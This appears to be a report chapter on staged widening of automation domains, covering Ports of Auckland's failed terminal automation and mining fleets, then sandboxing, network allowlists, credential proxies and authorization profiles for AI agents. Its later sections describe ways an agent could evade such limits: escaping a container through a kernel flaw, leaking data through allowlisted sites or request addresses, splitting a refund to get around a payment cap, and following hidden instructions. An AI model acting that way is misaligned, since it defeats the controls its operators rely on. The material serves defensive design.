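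### Auckland: live before it had a safety case

Ports of Auckland, the council-owned company that runs the port in New Zealand's largest city, signed a contract in November 2016 to automate its container terminal. It had no spare land to build and test a new yard, so it planned to convert the terminal while it continued to serve ships. Most operators automate a terminal when they build it, as ECT did in Rotterdam.

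*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth, Smith and Hendren, 2023) is the fullest account of the project. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which had warned against the project, commissioned the report. The port bought 27 driverless straddle carriers that could stack containers four high instead of three. These would work in the yard and serve road trucks, while people continued to drive the carriers under the quay cranes. The port expected its yearly capacity to rise from 900,000 twenty-foot container units to at least 1.6 million.

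Testing began in 2018. The test area grew to about a third of the terminal, but the port ran no more than six automated carriers at a time. In a video the port published in September 2019, the automated carriers completed four container moves while manual carriers completed 12. Construction had already cut the terminal's capacity by about 20% in 2018, and the port postponed the start from 2019 to 2020 to avoid another congested peak season.

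The automated part, in the north of the yard, went live in June 2020 and served its first ships that September, while the manual part continued in the south. In early November the port took the automated carriers offline for an urgent software fix. Later that month one carrier became overloaded, failed to make a turn, toppled over a concrete barrier and hit a container.

The port stopped all 27 carriers. A spokesman quoted in RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback* said that the system was still being tested and improved, and that the incident was roughly what the port might expect. That is reasonable for a fault found in testing, but this system was already handling customers' containers. Because the port treated the same months as both a test and a commercial service, it was hard to say what result would count as a failure.

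Auckland Council had ordered a review of safety across the port after a stevedore died in August 2020. The *Ports of Auckland Independent Health and Safety Review*, by the construction safety charity CHASNZ, came out in March 2021. The reviewers were impressed by the approach to automation and by the safety controls that the project team described, but they found that the project could not make a robust safety case for the carriers. They also found that the board had received too little independent technical advice to judge whether key projects met their safety requirements.

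This meant that nobody could show the carriers were safe enough, nine months after they had gone live, though they were not necessarily dangerous. The port should have justified widening the domain before doing so, but it was only now looking for an argument.

Its next step was to extend automation to the whole terminal. Ports of Auckland announced four conditions for this full roll-out:

1. The port would complete the safety assurance review that CHASNZ had recommended.
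2. The automated part of the terminal would reach an agreed level of productivity.
3. The software would reach an agreed level of stability.
4. The port's own people would be ready, with enough staff and all training complete.

The port declined to set a date until it had met all four, and promised customers eight weeks' notice after that. It said it would report on productivity and stability, but the announcement gave no figures for either. The announcement also did not name anyone independent to decide whether the port had passed, and it set no safety condition for the manual yard, which was still moving most of the containers.

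At about 3am on 17 June 2021, a software fault at Ports of Auckland made an automated carrier knock the container it was carrying into a stacked one. The port said a geofence, or virtual boundary, had kept people safe (Container News, *Ports of Auckland halts automated operations due to software malfunction*). It saw a very small possibility that people could be at risk in different circumstances, but suspended automated operations anyway (Port Technology, *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*, 2021).

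The port then returned much of the automated area to manual work and kept a smaller part for testing. Haworth and colleagues describe a new plan to enlarge the test area, then automate the whole northern berth, and finally automate the rest of the terminal. According to a project review, late March 2022 was a realistic date for the last step. The port enlarged the test area in mid-January 2022, but in June a new board and chief executive cancelled the project.

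The chief executive, Roger Gray, said the port could not make the system work, although it might consider another kind of automation in a few years (RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022)). The port wrote off about NZ$65 million, mainly for software and guidance systems. The wider terminal development had cost NZ$330 million, according to the NZ Herald, including cranes and a wharf that the port could still use.

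Haworth and colleagues estimate the total cost to the port and the economy at more than NZ$1.2 billion, which looks too high. About NZ$1 billion of that is for delayed imports, but an average delay of five days at their rate of NZ$1 per tonne per hour, applied to their figure of 3.4 million tonnes a year, gives only about NZ$600 million over the 18 months in question. The pandemic also made some of the delays worse.

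### Who changed the acceptance tests?

At the mayor's request, the new board commissioned a review of the project by Mark Binns, an infrastructure executive. Binns found that the port had changed vital test criteria, making the acceptance tests easier to pass, but he could not find out why. According to Newsroom's *Ousted Ports of Auckland boss hits back ahead of court hearing* (2022), Binns called the decision "incomprehensible" because people were already worried about the supplier's performance.

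Other findings help explain how this could happen. The NZ Herald reports that the contract lacked adequate guarantees of software performance, and that apparently nobody told the board. Senior managers' concerns about the project did not reach the board either. The supplier had consulted for the port since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the plan.

The port's former leaders reject the review. Tony Gibson, who was chief executive until 2021, told Newsroom that port-industry suppliers do not offer the guarantees Binns expected, because the software's performance depends on its operators. Gibson also said that the project leader had briefed every board meeting, that the business case rested on several years of documented decisions, and that Binns had never interviewed the software company. The former chair, Liz Coutts, hired lawyers to challenge findings that Coutts called predetermined.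 Binns recorded that former directors considered the cancellation a mistake, according to Cubic's *Furious Phil Goff on a future without port automation*.

The published review is two and a half pages long, so outsiders cannot check much of it. It doesn't establish which criteria changed or by how much. There can be good reasons to change a test, for instance if the original measured the wrong thing. But Gibson's reported replies do not address the acceptance tests, and a reviewer with access to the company should have been able to find the reason for such a change. Even if the new tests were sensible, passing them could not show that the system had met the port's original standard.

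### The manual yard

Haworth and colleagues argue that the project also made the port more dangerous for people. They write that managers pressed the manual drivers to make up the difference when the automated carriers were slow or out of service. The port offered bonuses to its most productive employees and required some to work up to 60 hours a week. Lost-time injuries rose from 5 per million hours worked in 2018 to 16 in 2021, and three stevedores died in less than four years.

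None of the deaths directly involved an automated machine. Laboom Dyer died after a manual straddle carrier tipped over in August 2018. A container fell on Pala'amo Kalati in August 2020, and Atiroa Tuaiti fell from a height on a ship in April 2022.

The dates only partly support the argument. Dyer's accident happened almost two years before the automated yard went live, so the driver cannot have been making up for its poor performance in service. At most, the construction work had left less room in the yard. The bonus scheme dated from a labour dispute in 2012, before the port decided to automate.

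The port's safety problems were older too. In *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson* (2024), the District Court of New Zealand describes two serious falls in 2014. After the first, the port admitted that it had not monitored its employees well enough to prevent unsafe practices. The injury rate covers the whole company, so it is a poor measure of what changed in the manual yard.

The claim about workload has better support. According to Haworth and colleagues, the port's own updates usually showed the automated yard below half capacity and the manual yard near or over capacity. The port was also 50 to 80 workers short by November 2020, after it stopped replacing people whose jobs it expected to automate. The project probably added to the pressure on manual drivers, but the evidence is too mixed to show how many injuries resulted. An operator monitoring only the automated yard would have missed those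 injuries.

### Mixed fleets

In Auckland, a line across the yard separated the automated carriers from the manual ones, but in a mixed fleet both kinds of vehicle share the same roads. One mine operator chose a mixed fleet because it had 82 trucks to convert and separate circuits were impractical. Such an operator cannot take every truck out of service at once, so it has to run automated and manual trucks together for some time.

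The risk changes as trucks are converted. If all 82 trucks work the same hours on the same routes, and any two are equally likely to meet, the number of possible meetings between an autonomous truck and a manned one is A × (82 − A), where A is the number converted so far.

| Trucks converted | Autonomous–manned pairs | Manned trucks each autonomous truck can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 592 | 74 |
| 20 | 1,240 | 62 |
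| 41 | 1,681 | 41 |
| 62 | 1,240 | 20 |
| 82 | 0 | 0 |

Exposure peaks when half the fleet is autonomous, because that is when there are the most possible pairs of one autonomous and one manned truck. A good record with the first eight autonomous trucks therefore covers only about a third as many pairs as the operator will have at the midpoint. Between the 20th conversion and the 62nd, near misses with manned haul trucks per autonomous truck hour would fall by about two thirds even if the autonomous trucks drove no better, because they would meet fewer manned trucks. An operator can correct for this by counting near misses per encounter instead of per hour. The table leaves out water carts, graders and light vehicles, which would still be on the roads after the last conversion.

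Manufacturers have approached mixed traffic in stages. Hitachi first ran three autonomous trucks alone in a separate part of an Australian mine, then began to introduce manned equipment, according to Mining Magazine. *Navigating This Guideline*, an online guide to mixed fleets of haul trucks underground, recommends assessing the operating domain early, as part of deciding whether a project is feasible.

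Results are much harder to find than plans. The published comparisons from Jimblebar, Rio Tinto and BHP cover different kinds of truck or site. None compares mixed routes with autonomous-only routes, the comparison an operator would need before choosing between them.

### Terminal trucks at Maasvlakte II

The Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam already has driverless vehicles between the quay and the yard. It is now adding 30 electric automated terminal trucks to carry containers between its rail terminal and the stacks. Terberg (2025), which supplies the trucks, describes them as the first automated fleet to work in mixed traffic at a port terminal.

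APM Terminals tells visiting truck drivers that its automated trucks have their own lanes near the rail terminal and use the two right-hand lanes at each stack. The automated trucks also mix with ordinary traffic around the stacks, where many of the drivers work for outside companies. The company tells these drivers never to assume that an automated truck will stop for them, which is sensible advice given the over-trust suspected in mines.

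The warning lights are well designed in one respect. Both a blue light and no light mean that the truck may start moving, so a failed lamp should not make anyone think the truck is safe to approach. A red light means that the truck has malfunctioned, and people could still wrongly assume that it cannot move, as the mine recovery crews did with trucks in exception mode.

The terminal expects the trucks to run without safety drivers from the first quarter of 2027. Visiting drivers will have to pass an extra safety test from then on, although they can take it earlier. If the terminal made the test compulsory some months before removing the safety drivers, it could see how well visitors who had passed it behaved while there was still someone in the cab to correct mistakes. The terminal is also expanding, and it is reversing the direction of traffic to reduce the number of crossings.

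Terberg says the new fleet follows a successful pilot and extensive testing, but neither Terberg nor APM Terminals' safety information gives the distance driven, the number of interventions or a list of failures. The companies may have good data, but outsiders cannot yet judge the decision to remove the safety drivers. The most useful figures would be how often those drivers intervened and an estimate of how many interventions prevented a collision.

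### Rasmussen's account of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation of why organisations end up closer to an accident than anyone intended. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes work as moving within a space that has three limits. If work crosses the first, the organisation loses too much money to survive. If it crosses the second, people have more work than they will accept, and if it crosses the third, they lose control and accidents happen.

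Managers look for savings, which moves the work away from the economic limit, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves the work away from the workload limit. Both tend to push the work towards the safety limit. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it.

Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter this pressure, but only for as long as they continued. Extra layers of protection do not solve the problem either. When someone neglects one layer, the others usually prevent an accident, so several layers can weaken before anyone notices.

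Auckland's manual yard fits this account closely. The carriers had an alarm that sounded when a driver risked tipping over. In 2017 the port began a programme to reduce these alarms, according to Haworth and colleagues. When the number fell, the port ended the programme, and the alarms returned to their earlier level. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality* criticises the port for failing to act on worryingly high alarm rates. Dyer had set off many alarms but kept receiving the productivity bonus.

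The automated yard fits this pattern less well. Shipping lines were charging customers extra to use Auckland, and the port's yearly payments to the council had fallen from more than NZ$50 million to an average of NZ$10 million. Even so, the port repeatedly stopped its automated carriers, gave up its go-live dates and eventually cancelled the project. The easier acceptance tests are the main sign of drift there. The cases may differ because a crash involving a large driverless machine attracts immediate attention, whereas a driver taking corners a little too fast does not.

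The automation project may also have distracted management from safety. Automation made up 25% of Gibson's performance targets for the 2020 financial year, and health and safety made up 30% the following year. At Gibson's trial over Kalati's death, the prosecution argued that the project had diverted the chief executive from safety. The defence replied that automation was a way to make the port safer. The District Court of New Zealand convicted Gibson without deciding this point. The High Court upheld the conviction in April 2026, finding that Gibson had been on notice since at least late 2018 that the port struggled to monitor how people actually worked (Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026)).

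At the Wilpinjong coal mine, the operator went from one semi-autonomous dozer to four in three years without considering whether it needed more controls. These small steps look like drift, but the investigation provides little evidence about cost or workload. The operator with 82 trucks, by contrast, widened the domain openly and for a practical reason, which makes its decision easier to challenge than a gradual change.

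It is too early to tell whether commercial pressure will lower the standard for widening the domain at Maasvlakte II. The supplier announced the 2027 start two years ahead, and a date like that can create pressure if testing runs late. But meeting the date would not show that anyone had lowered the standard.

A weakness of Rasmussen's account as a guide to decisions is that an investigator can find some cost or workload pressure that might have caused almost any accident. The account is more useful if an operator chooses warning signs in advance, such as alarms per hour, overtime, overdue inspections and the number of test conditions managers have waived.

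### What a narrow domain costs

Restricting a domain also has drawbacks, which may affect people outside it. Auckland's automated yard took up a third of the terminal. By March 2021 it had handled about 50,000 containers in nine months, which Haworth and colleagues compare with a total of about 650,000. The total seems to count twenty-foot units, and many containers are longer, so the automated share was probably between 8% and 12%. The rest had to go through the other two thirds. The small first stage therefore added to the pressure on the manual drivers, and so did each retreat from automation until the port returned the space to them.

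Delay can also leave people in dangerous jobs. Dyer died when a manual carrier tipped over, but nobody was on board when an automated carrier toppled in November 2020. Haight and Burgess-Limerick similarly argue that automation in mining can spare loader drivers from vibration, collisions and head injuries from a bucket catching the tunnel wall.

The Jimblebar injury rates are about 233 per million hours for manned trucks and 8 for driverless ones. At those rates, a mine with 78 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would have roughly 105 more injuries for every year it delayed conversion, mostly to backs, necks and shoulders. Even if driverless trucks killed nobody, each year of delay would add only about 0.03 fatal incidents, at the assumed rate of 0.4 a year per 1,000 manned trucks.

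This is a strong argument for converting trucks inside a zone the operator already controls well, but a weaker one for mixing converted trucks with manned traffic. If mixing is the only way to convert a fleet, the operator should compare the risk during the transition with the injuries a faster conversion would prevent.

The financial benefits are less certain. Haworth and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which automated ports cut operating expenses by 15–35% but lost 7–15% in productivity, which the industry had expected to rise. A port might therefore handle fewer containers even after widening its automated domain.

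### Writing a stage gate

A stage gate is a set of conditions, fixed in advance, that an operator must meet before widening the domain. Auckland's four conditions covered useful subjects, but a gate also needs numbers, a measurement method and someone independent to decide. The table gives an example for a port in Auckland's position, with illustrative thresholds. A real port would have to justify its own.

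| Subject | Condition for widening | Trigger for retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Independent engineers accept it for the full number of machines | An important assumption proves false |
| Unexpected movement | None in 30,000 carrier hours on the current software | One event |
| Productivity | At least 90% of the manual rate for eight weeks in a row | Below 75% for two weeks |
| Manual yard | Tip alarms and injuries per hour no higher than before the stage | Tip alarms 25% above that level for a month |
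| Staffing | All posts filled and all training complete | Overtime above an agreed limit |

By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without an unexpected movement would put the upper bound on the rate at about one per 10,000 hours. Six carriers working 12 hours a day would need almost 14 months to log those hours, while all 27 would need about three. Running the full fleet would also reveal faults that appear only when many machines are working at once, but it would put more machines at risk, so the port would have to keep people out of the area during the test.

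The operator could weaken this gate without changing any number, by repeating the test. Suppose a system has only a 5% chance of completing a test without a failure. If the operator runs the test ten times and counts only the best result, the chance of passing rises to 40%. A retest makes sense after engineers have found and fixed a fault, but they should have to explain what they changed, and the decision-maker should see every earlier attempt.

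Sometimes an operator will need to change a threshold. A written rule can allow this while making it hard to do quietly:

- The person who proposes the change records the reason and the likely effect on safety.
- Someone with no responsibility for the schedule or budget approves it.
- The board receives the results under both the old threshold and the new one.
- The new threshold applies only to tests that start after the change.

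Under these rules, Auckland's board would have known that the acceptance tests had become easier, and Binns could have found out why. The rules would not stop a determined board from lowering the standard, but its members would have to sign the decision.

Whoever decides whether to widen the domain should not earn a bonus for widening it. The chief executive can still have automation targets, as Gibson did, if someone else makes the decision. CHASNZ recommended that the port's board require evidence from competent professionals, such as a safety case or a hazard and operability study, in which a team looks for ways a design could depart from its intended operation. The port had commissioned outside reviews before, but CHASNZ found them limited in scope and not technical.

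The evidence also has to reflect how people actually work. In March 2019 the port's internal report on the risks of handling loads said that the controls were still effective and that automation was improving them, but warned that its table of incidents was probably incomplete because people were underreporting. The District Court of New Zealand concluded that such reports gave senior managers no real insight into how people worked. Underreporting could have allowed a system to pass a stage gate based on the same figures. Direct observation, confidential interviews and automatic records such as tip alarms would be harder to distort.

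### Conditions for retreat

If an operator sets conditions for widening the domain but none for retreating, it can continue at a wider stage after the evidence for that stage no longer holds. Retreat conditions work best when the operator sets them at the same time as the conditions for widening, before it has spent money or made promises to customers. Auckland retreated in June 2021, but it decided to do so after the event, and a management team under more pressure might have carried on.

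The operator should state how far to pull back for each trigger. After an unexplained movement, a shift supervisor should be able to stop the whole fleet without asking anyone more senior. After a fall in productivity, it may be enough to return part of the yard to manual work at the end of the week. If every retreat shut down everything, it would be so expensive that managers would hesitate to order one.

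An operator can return to the old way of working only if it still exists. Auckland had let its manual workforce shrink, and by the time it cancelled the project its manual carriers were near the end of their useful lives. It had also planned to close the terminal for 84 hours for the full roll-out and remove light poles that only the manual operation needed. An operator should delay such steps until the wider stage has run successfully for an agreed period, and until then keep enough drivers and machines to resume manual work. The initial budget should cover the cost.

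After a retreat, the operator needs to find the cause, show that the correction works and pass the gate again before returning to the wider domain. If it cannot find the cause, it should stay at the smaller stage, no matter how long the machines have since run without another failure. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the next 1,000.

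## Setting and enforcing a domain for an AI agent

An operator restricts an AI agent by listing what it can access and what it can do, because the agent has no position on a map. The table shows the usual limits, with examples from an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, and the nearest counterpart of each limit in a mine or port.

| Limit | Example for a refund agent | Counterpart in a mine or port |
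|---|---|---|
| Files | Can read the refund policy but not change it | Lanes on the digital map |
| Machines | Runs on one server | The pit or yard where the vehicle may run |
| Networks | Connects only to the order system and the payment company | Entry and exit points |
| Accounts | Has its own login, without administrator rights | The vehicle's authorisation to run in the zone |
| Tools | Looks up orders, pays refunds, replies to customers | Tasks such as hauling, tipping or stacking |
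| Data | Sees the order in question but no card numbers | **None** |
| Spending | Pays up to $100 a time | **None** |
| Rate of action | Pays up to 20 refunds an hour | Speed limit |
| Duration | Loses access after an eight-hour shift | Permission line, which a truck holds only for a time |
| People it may contact | Writes only to the customer who asked for the refund | **None** |

A mine operator controls who comes near its trucks, and a truck usually has to cross the site's boundary to hurt someone outside it. An AI agent can harm outsiders without leaving its domain, because it can start conversations, spend the company's money and copy data. For example, a refund agent could send a customer's address to the wrong person in an email it had permission to send.

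The conditions in which an agent operates also matter. *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, includes users, languages and legal jurisdictions in an agent's operating context. Software can easily check some of these, such as the language of a message, but it cannot detect others, just as haul trucks cannot detect wet roads. For example, if consumer law changes, the refund agent will keep applying the old policy until someone updates it.

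### How much the agent does alone

An operator also has to decide how often the agent must involve a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats this as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. It defines five levels by the role that the user plays. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

1. Operator: a member of staff handles the refund and asks the agent for help.
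2. Collaborator: they share the work, and the member of staff can take over any part of it.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks for advice along the way.
4. Approver: the agent involves staff only when it is stuck or a refund needs their consent.
5. Observer: staff can read the log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

The same agent, with the same tools, could work at any of these levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a weak agent can run alone on a simple task. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. An operator can widen a domain by adding tools or by reducing supervision, but should avoid doing both at once, for the same reason as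 a mine.

The choices are separate, but their risks interact, since running without supervision is much more dangerous for an agent that can pay refunds than for one that can only add them up. The essay's proposal for autonomy certificates allows for this. An independent body would certify the highest level at which a particular agent may run, given its model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. The essay also suggests that the fifth level may be justifiable in a closed environment such as a sandbox.

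Its proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes alone gets the highest level. But a weak agent designed to run without supervision would fail the first round, and could get a lower level than a strong agent of the same design. The test therefore mixes capability with autonomy, which the essay was meant to separate. The essay calls code inspection insufficient because it doesn't capture how users and agents interact, but inspection would at least show which actions the software holds until a person responds.

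### Means of enforcement

A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Operating-system isolation restricts an agent by checking each of these requests against a set of rules and blocking those that break them. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rules also apply to any program the agent starts, so the agent cannot avoid them by writing and running a script.

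According to Anthropic's 2025 sandboxing documentation, Claude Code's sandboxed commands could by default read most of the computer but change files only in the folder where the user had started Claude Code. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a similar limit on changes, with network access off by default. A limit on changes doesn't stop an agent from disclosing what it reads, so an agent that can read widely needs tight network limits. Anthropic argues that each kind of limit depends on the other, because without network limits an agent could send out private login keys, and without file limits it could alter files in a way that let it out of the sandbox.

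Containers and virtual machines separate the agent from the rest of the computer. A container gives the agent its own files and hides other programs from it, but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A kernel flaw might therefore let an agent out of a container, whereas an agent in a virtual machine would also need a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Virtual machines generally use more memory and take longer to start. An operator can delete either one after each task, along with anything harmful the agent left inside.

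A network allowlist names the sites an agent may contact. Claude Code's sandbox routes traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that blocks connections to other sites. One broad entry can make the whole list unsafe. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a site such as GitHub, where developers store and share code, may let data leak, since anyone can open an account there and receive what the agent uploads. OpenAI lets users of Codex's cloud version restrict the agent to requests that normally only fetch information. This reduces the risk, but an agent can still send out a small amount of data by including it in the address it requests.

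Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what an agent can do on other systems. If a token expires after 15 minutes and works for only one project, a thief gains much less from it than from an employee's password. Keeping the credential away from the agent is safer still. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent sends its code changes to a proxy. The proxy checks that they are going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project) before adding the real token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

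An operator can also give the agent a copy of the data to work on. A coding agent usually edits its own copy of a program, and a developer decides whether to merge the changes. Working on a copy protects the original from mistakes. But leaking a copy of a real customer database does as much damage as leaking the original, so an agent under test should be given made-up customer records.

When an agent has to act on a real system, the operator can make its actions reversible. A shop could hold each refund for half a day before sending the money, or move deleted files to a folder where staff can restore them. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Someone must also notice a mistake in time to reverse it, so a half-day hold does little good if staff check the refunds once a week.

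An agent can be required to get human approval for actions that are too risky to allow freely but too useful to forbid. This limit is enforced only if the software blocks the action until someone approves it. If the agent is merely instructed to ask first, it can still act without asking. Approval also depends on people reading what they approve, which the section on widening an agent's permissions discusses.

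### Limits in the model's instructions

An operator can tell a refund agent never to pay more than $100, or set the payment software to reject larger refunds. The instruction depends on the model following it, while the software limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the software works and the agent cannot change its settings.

Even a low rate of disobedience makes a breach likely over enough refunds. Suppose the agent follows the instruction 99.9% of the time and handles 160 refunds in a shift. If its failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a shift is 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15%. Over 30 shifts, it is more than 99%. Failures may well cluster, though, because a message that tricks the agent once can work again, and customers share messages that work.

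The World Economic Forum similarly distinguishes between constraints in the model, which developers add through training or prompts, and constraints in the surrounding system, such as restrictions on tools. It advises organisations to focus on controls they can observe and enforce at the system level. Constraints in the model resemble cones that mark a boundary in a mine, while those in the system resemble a windrow that physically blocks vehicles.

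Instructions are still necessary because software can enforce only what it can check. Payment software can check whether a payment exceeds $100, but it cannot easily check whether a customer's kettle was faulty. An operator has to leave that judgement to the model or a person, and use external limits to contain the loss if the judgement is wrong.

External limits can also be wrong. The drill rig that crossed a line of cones in 2018 was following an incorrect boundary, and an agent would likewise follow a mistyped limit of $1,000. The operator's written description of the domain can differ from the permissions that engineers set, just as a mine's digital map can differ from the markings on the ground.

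### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

The World Economic Forum, working with the consulting company Capgemini, proposes a single document that ties the description to the permissions. It calls this the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation writes one for each use of an agent, so the same agent could have a narrow profile in customer service and a wider one in software testing. Each profile has seven sections:

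- the agent's identity, purpose and limits
- its operating context
- its authority, and the actions with serious consequences
- the controls that enforce those limits
- the evidence for releasing it or widening its authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- approvals and dates for review.

The section on authority sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The refund agent might be permitted to pay $40, need approval to pay $90, and be prohibited from changing a customer's bank details. The organisation also keeps a register of consequential actions, which records whether each is reversible, who approves it and where a disputed case goes.

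The most useful requirement is that every limit on the agent's authority must have a technical enforcement point. A limit that exists only in the written policy would fail this requirement before the agent went live. Engineers must also test that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down, and no critical limit may rely solely on another AI system for oversight. The World Economic Forum eventually wants profiles to be machine-readable so that software can enforce them directly. That would remove one source of mismatch between the profile and the controls, although the software would then also enforce any mistake in the profile.

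The guide has a simple rule for agents that call on other agents. If agent A calls agent B, and their permissions are the sets P(A) and P(B), B may use only the permissions that both have:

P = P(A) ∩ P(B)

Suppose a refund agent can read orders and pay refunds, while a bookkeeping agent can read orders and export the customer list. When the refund agent calls the bookkeeping agent, the bookkeeping agent may only read orders, the only permission the two agents share. Without this rule, someone who tricked the refund agent could use it to obtain the customer list, which the refund agent has no right to export. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The rule does not prevent every policy violation. The World Economic Forum also warns that agents can collectively break a policy even when each one meets its own requirements.

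The guide draws on workshops and interviews with people from the industry, but gives no measurements to support the expected benefits, such as faster deployment at lower risk. Capgemini sells advice on deploying AI, so it benefits if organisations adopt such a process. The profile is best treated as a good checklist whose benefits have not yet been shown. It also requires a lot of paperwork for a small agent, though the guide allows less detail where the risk is low.

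### Microsoft's draft code

An external limit can block an action, but it does not determine what the agent tries next. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released on 14 September 2026, requires Microsoft's own models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

Suppose a customer is owed $250 and the payment software rejects any refund above $100. The refund agent could pay $100, $100 and $50, and the software would accept all three payments. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should instead report that it cannot complete the refund. The shop could also limit the total refunded on each order, but someone would have to think of that in advance, and there will usually be another workaround that nobody has thought of.

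Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that, under the draft, models must stay within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. They must also make their reasoning visible and may not resist correction or shutdown. Any agent they delegate work to must operate under limits at least as strict.

These are still rules for the model's behaviour, so they have the same weakness as other instructions. A model may also fail to recognise a workaround. For example, a model that doesn't understand what the $100 limit is for might see splitting a refund into three payments as a sensible way to help a customer. Microsoft planned six weeks of public consultation and intends to use a revised code to guide model development from 2027, so there is no record yet of how well models trained on it comply.

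Operators also need to measure performance in a way that supports a rule like this. If a shop judges its agent by the share of requests it completes, an agent that correctly stops at a limit will look worse than one that splits payments to get around it. The shop could count these stops separately and treat them as requests for a person to handle.

It is also acceptable for an agent that reaches a limit to ask for permission instead of failing. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may ask the user for permission to run it outside, unless an administrator has turned this option off. Asking openly leaves the decision with a person, so it is not a workaround under Microsoft's rule. But each approval widens the domain for that command, often while the user is busy with something else.

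### The refund agent's largest loss

When limits on spending, rate and checking are all in place, an operator can calculate the most that an agent could lose before anyone looks at its work:

L = a × r × T

Here a is the largest single payment, r is the number of payments allowed per hour and T is the number of hours between checks. If the refund agent may pay up to $100 a time, 20 times an hour, and someone checks every 8 hours, the largest loss is $100 × 20 × 8 = $16,000. This maximum is the same whether the cause is a software fault, a fraudulent customer or a model that deliberately disobeys, as long as the limits hold.

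| Change | Largest loss before a check |
|---|---|
| None | $16,000 |
| Refunds of up to $50 | $8,000 |
| 5 refunds an hour | $4,000 |
| A check every 2 hours | $4,000 |
| All three of these changes | $500 |
| A cap of $2,000 on the total between checks | $2,000 |
| No check from 5pm on Friday to 9am on Monday | $128,000 |
| Ten copies of the agent, each with its own limits | $160,000 |

The loss is proportional to each of the three limits, so halving any one of them halves the loss. But tightening each limit has a different drawback. A lower payment limit sends more customers to staff, a lower rate makes customers wait when the shop is busy, and more frequent checks take up staff time.

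A cap on the total often interferes less with the agent's normal work. Suppose the agent normally pays six refunds an hour, averaging $30 each. That comes to $1,440 in eight hours, so a $2,000 cap would rarely block a normal refund, yet it would cut the largest possible loss by seven eighths. If a faulty batch of kettles caused a surge in refunds, the cap would hold up genuine ones until someone raised it. It is reasonable to involve a person then, because a sudden rise in refunds could also be a sign of fraud.

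The last two rows of the table show that the figure can grow even if nobody changes the limits on a single agent. An eight-hour check may lapse at weekends, and a busy shop may start more copies. Running ten copies does not spread the risk much, since they probably use the same model. As the World Economic Forum points out, one weakness in a shared model can affect all of an organisation's agents at once. The shop should therefore put the limit on the account that pays the refunds, so that all the copies share it.

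How much the agent can pay out between checks also depends on how the software counts hours and how quickly the checker acts. If the software counts refunds by the clock hour and the checks are at 9.30am and 5.30pm, the period between them includes parts of nine clock hours, so the agent could make 180 payments instead of 160. If the checker then takes an hour to review them and stop the agent, it could pay another $2,000, much as a haul truck keeps moving for some distance after a stop command.

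A check also has to find the problem. If eight of the 160 refunds are wrong and the checker reads 20 at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that the checker sees none of the eight and the agent continues for another shift. Losses can therefore reach several times $16,000, the most the agent can lose before a check, by the time someone notices the problem. Holding refunds for 12 hours would let the checker cancel wrong payments from the whole shift, but only those the check had found.

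### Harms without a dollar limit

The calculation works because each refund has a maximum value and those values can be added together. Neither is true of a data leak. If the agent can search the whole customer database, one query could expose everyone in it, and the refund limits would not apply.

The shop can limit the number of records instead. If the order system lets the agent open 20 records an hour, the agent can expose at most 160 in eight hours. This limit is useful, but the number of records is a poor measure of harm. A leaked list of kettle purchases may do little damage, while a single address could put a customer in serious danger if it reached a violent former partner. More frequent checks would reduce the number of records exposed, but the shop can't take back information that someone has already read.

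An agent can also cause harm by failing to act. One that wrongly refused every refund would have a loss of $0 under the formula. One that mainly refused customers who wrote in poor English would also stay within all its limits, and a checker who read only the payments would see nothing wrong. The shop would also have to sample refusals and compare them across groups of customers.

Another gap is that the agent might promise a customer that the shop will replace a $900 appliance, and the shop might have to honour that promise. The World Economic Forum treats the power to make binding commitments as a separate kind of authority, which an organisation has to grant explicitly. The shop could restrict the agent to a fixed set of replies, but the agent would then be less helpful with unusual questions.

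The simplest way to protect data is to withhold whatever the agent does not need. A refund agent can usually work with an order number, the price and the reason for the return. If the payment company sends the money back to the original card, the agent does not need the card number or the customer's address.

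## How confined AI agents have failed

An AI agent's limits can fail because someone put them in the wrong place, because the agent found a way past them, or because an outsider steered the agent. An agent can also do harm while staying within its limits.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Nearest counterpart in a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced boundary | The agent can reach something its operator believes is closed | Trucks enter an area that people think they have locked |
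| Exceeding limits to finish a task | The agent finds a way round a limit, or ignores it, because that helps with the task | **None** |
| Hidden instructions | Text from outside steers the agent | An intrusion |
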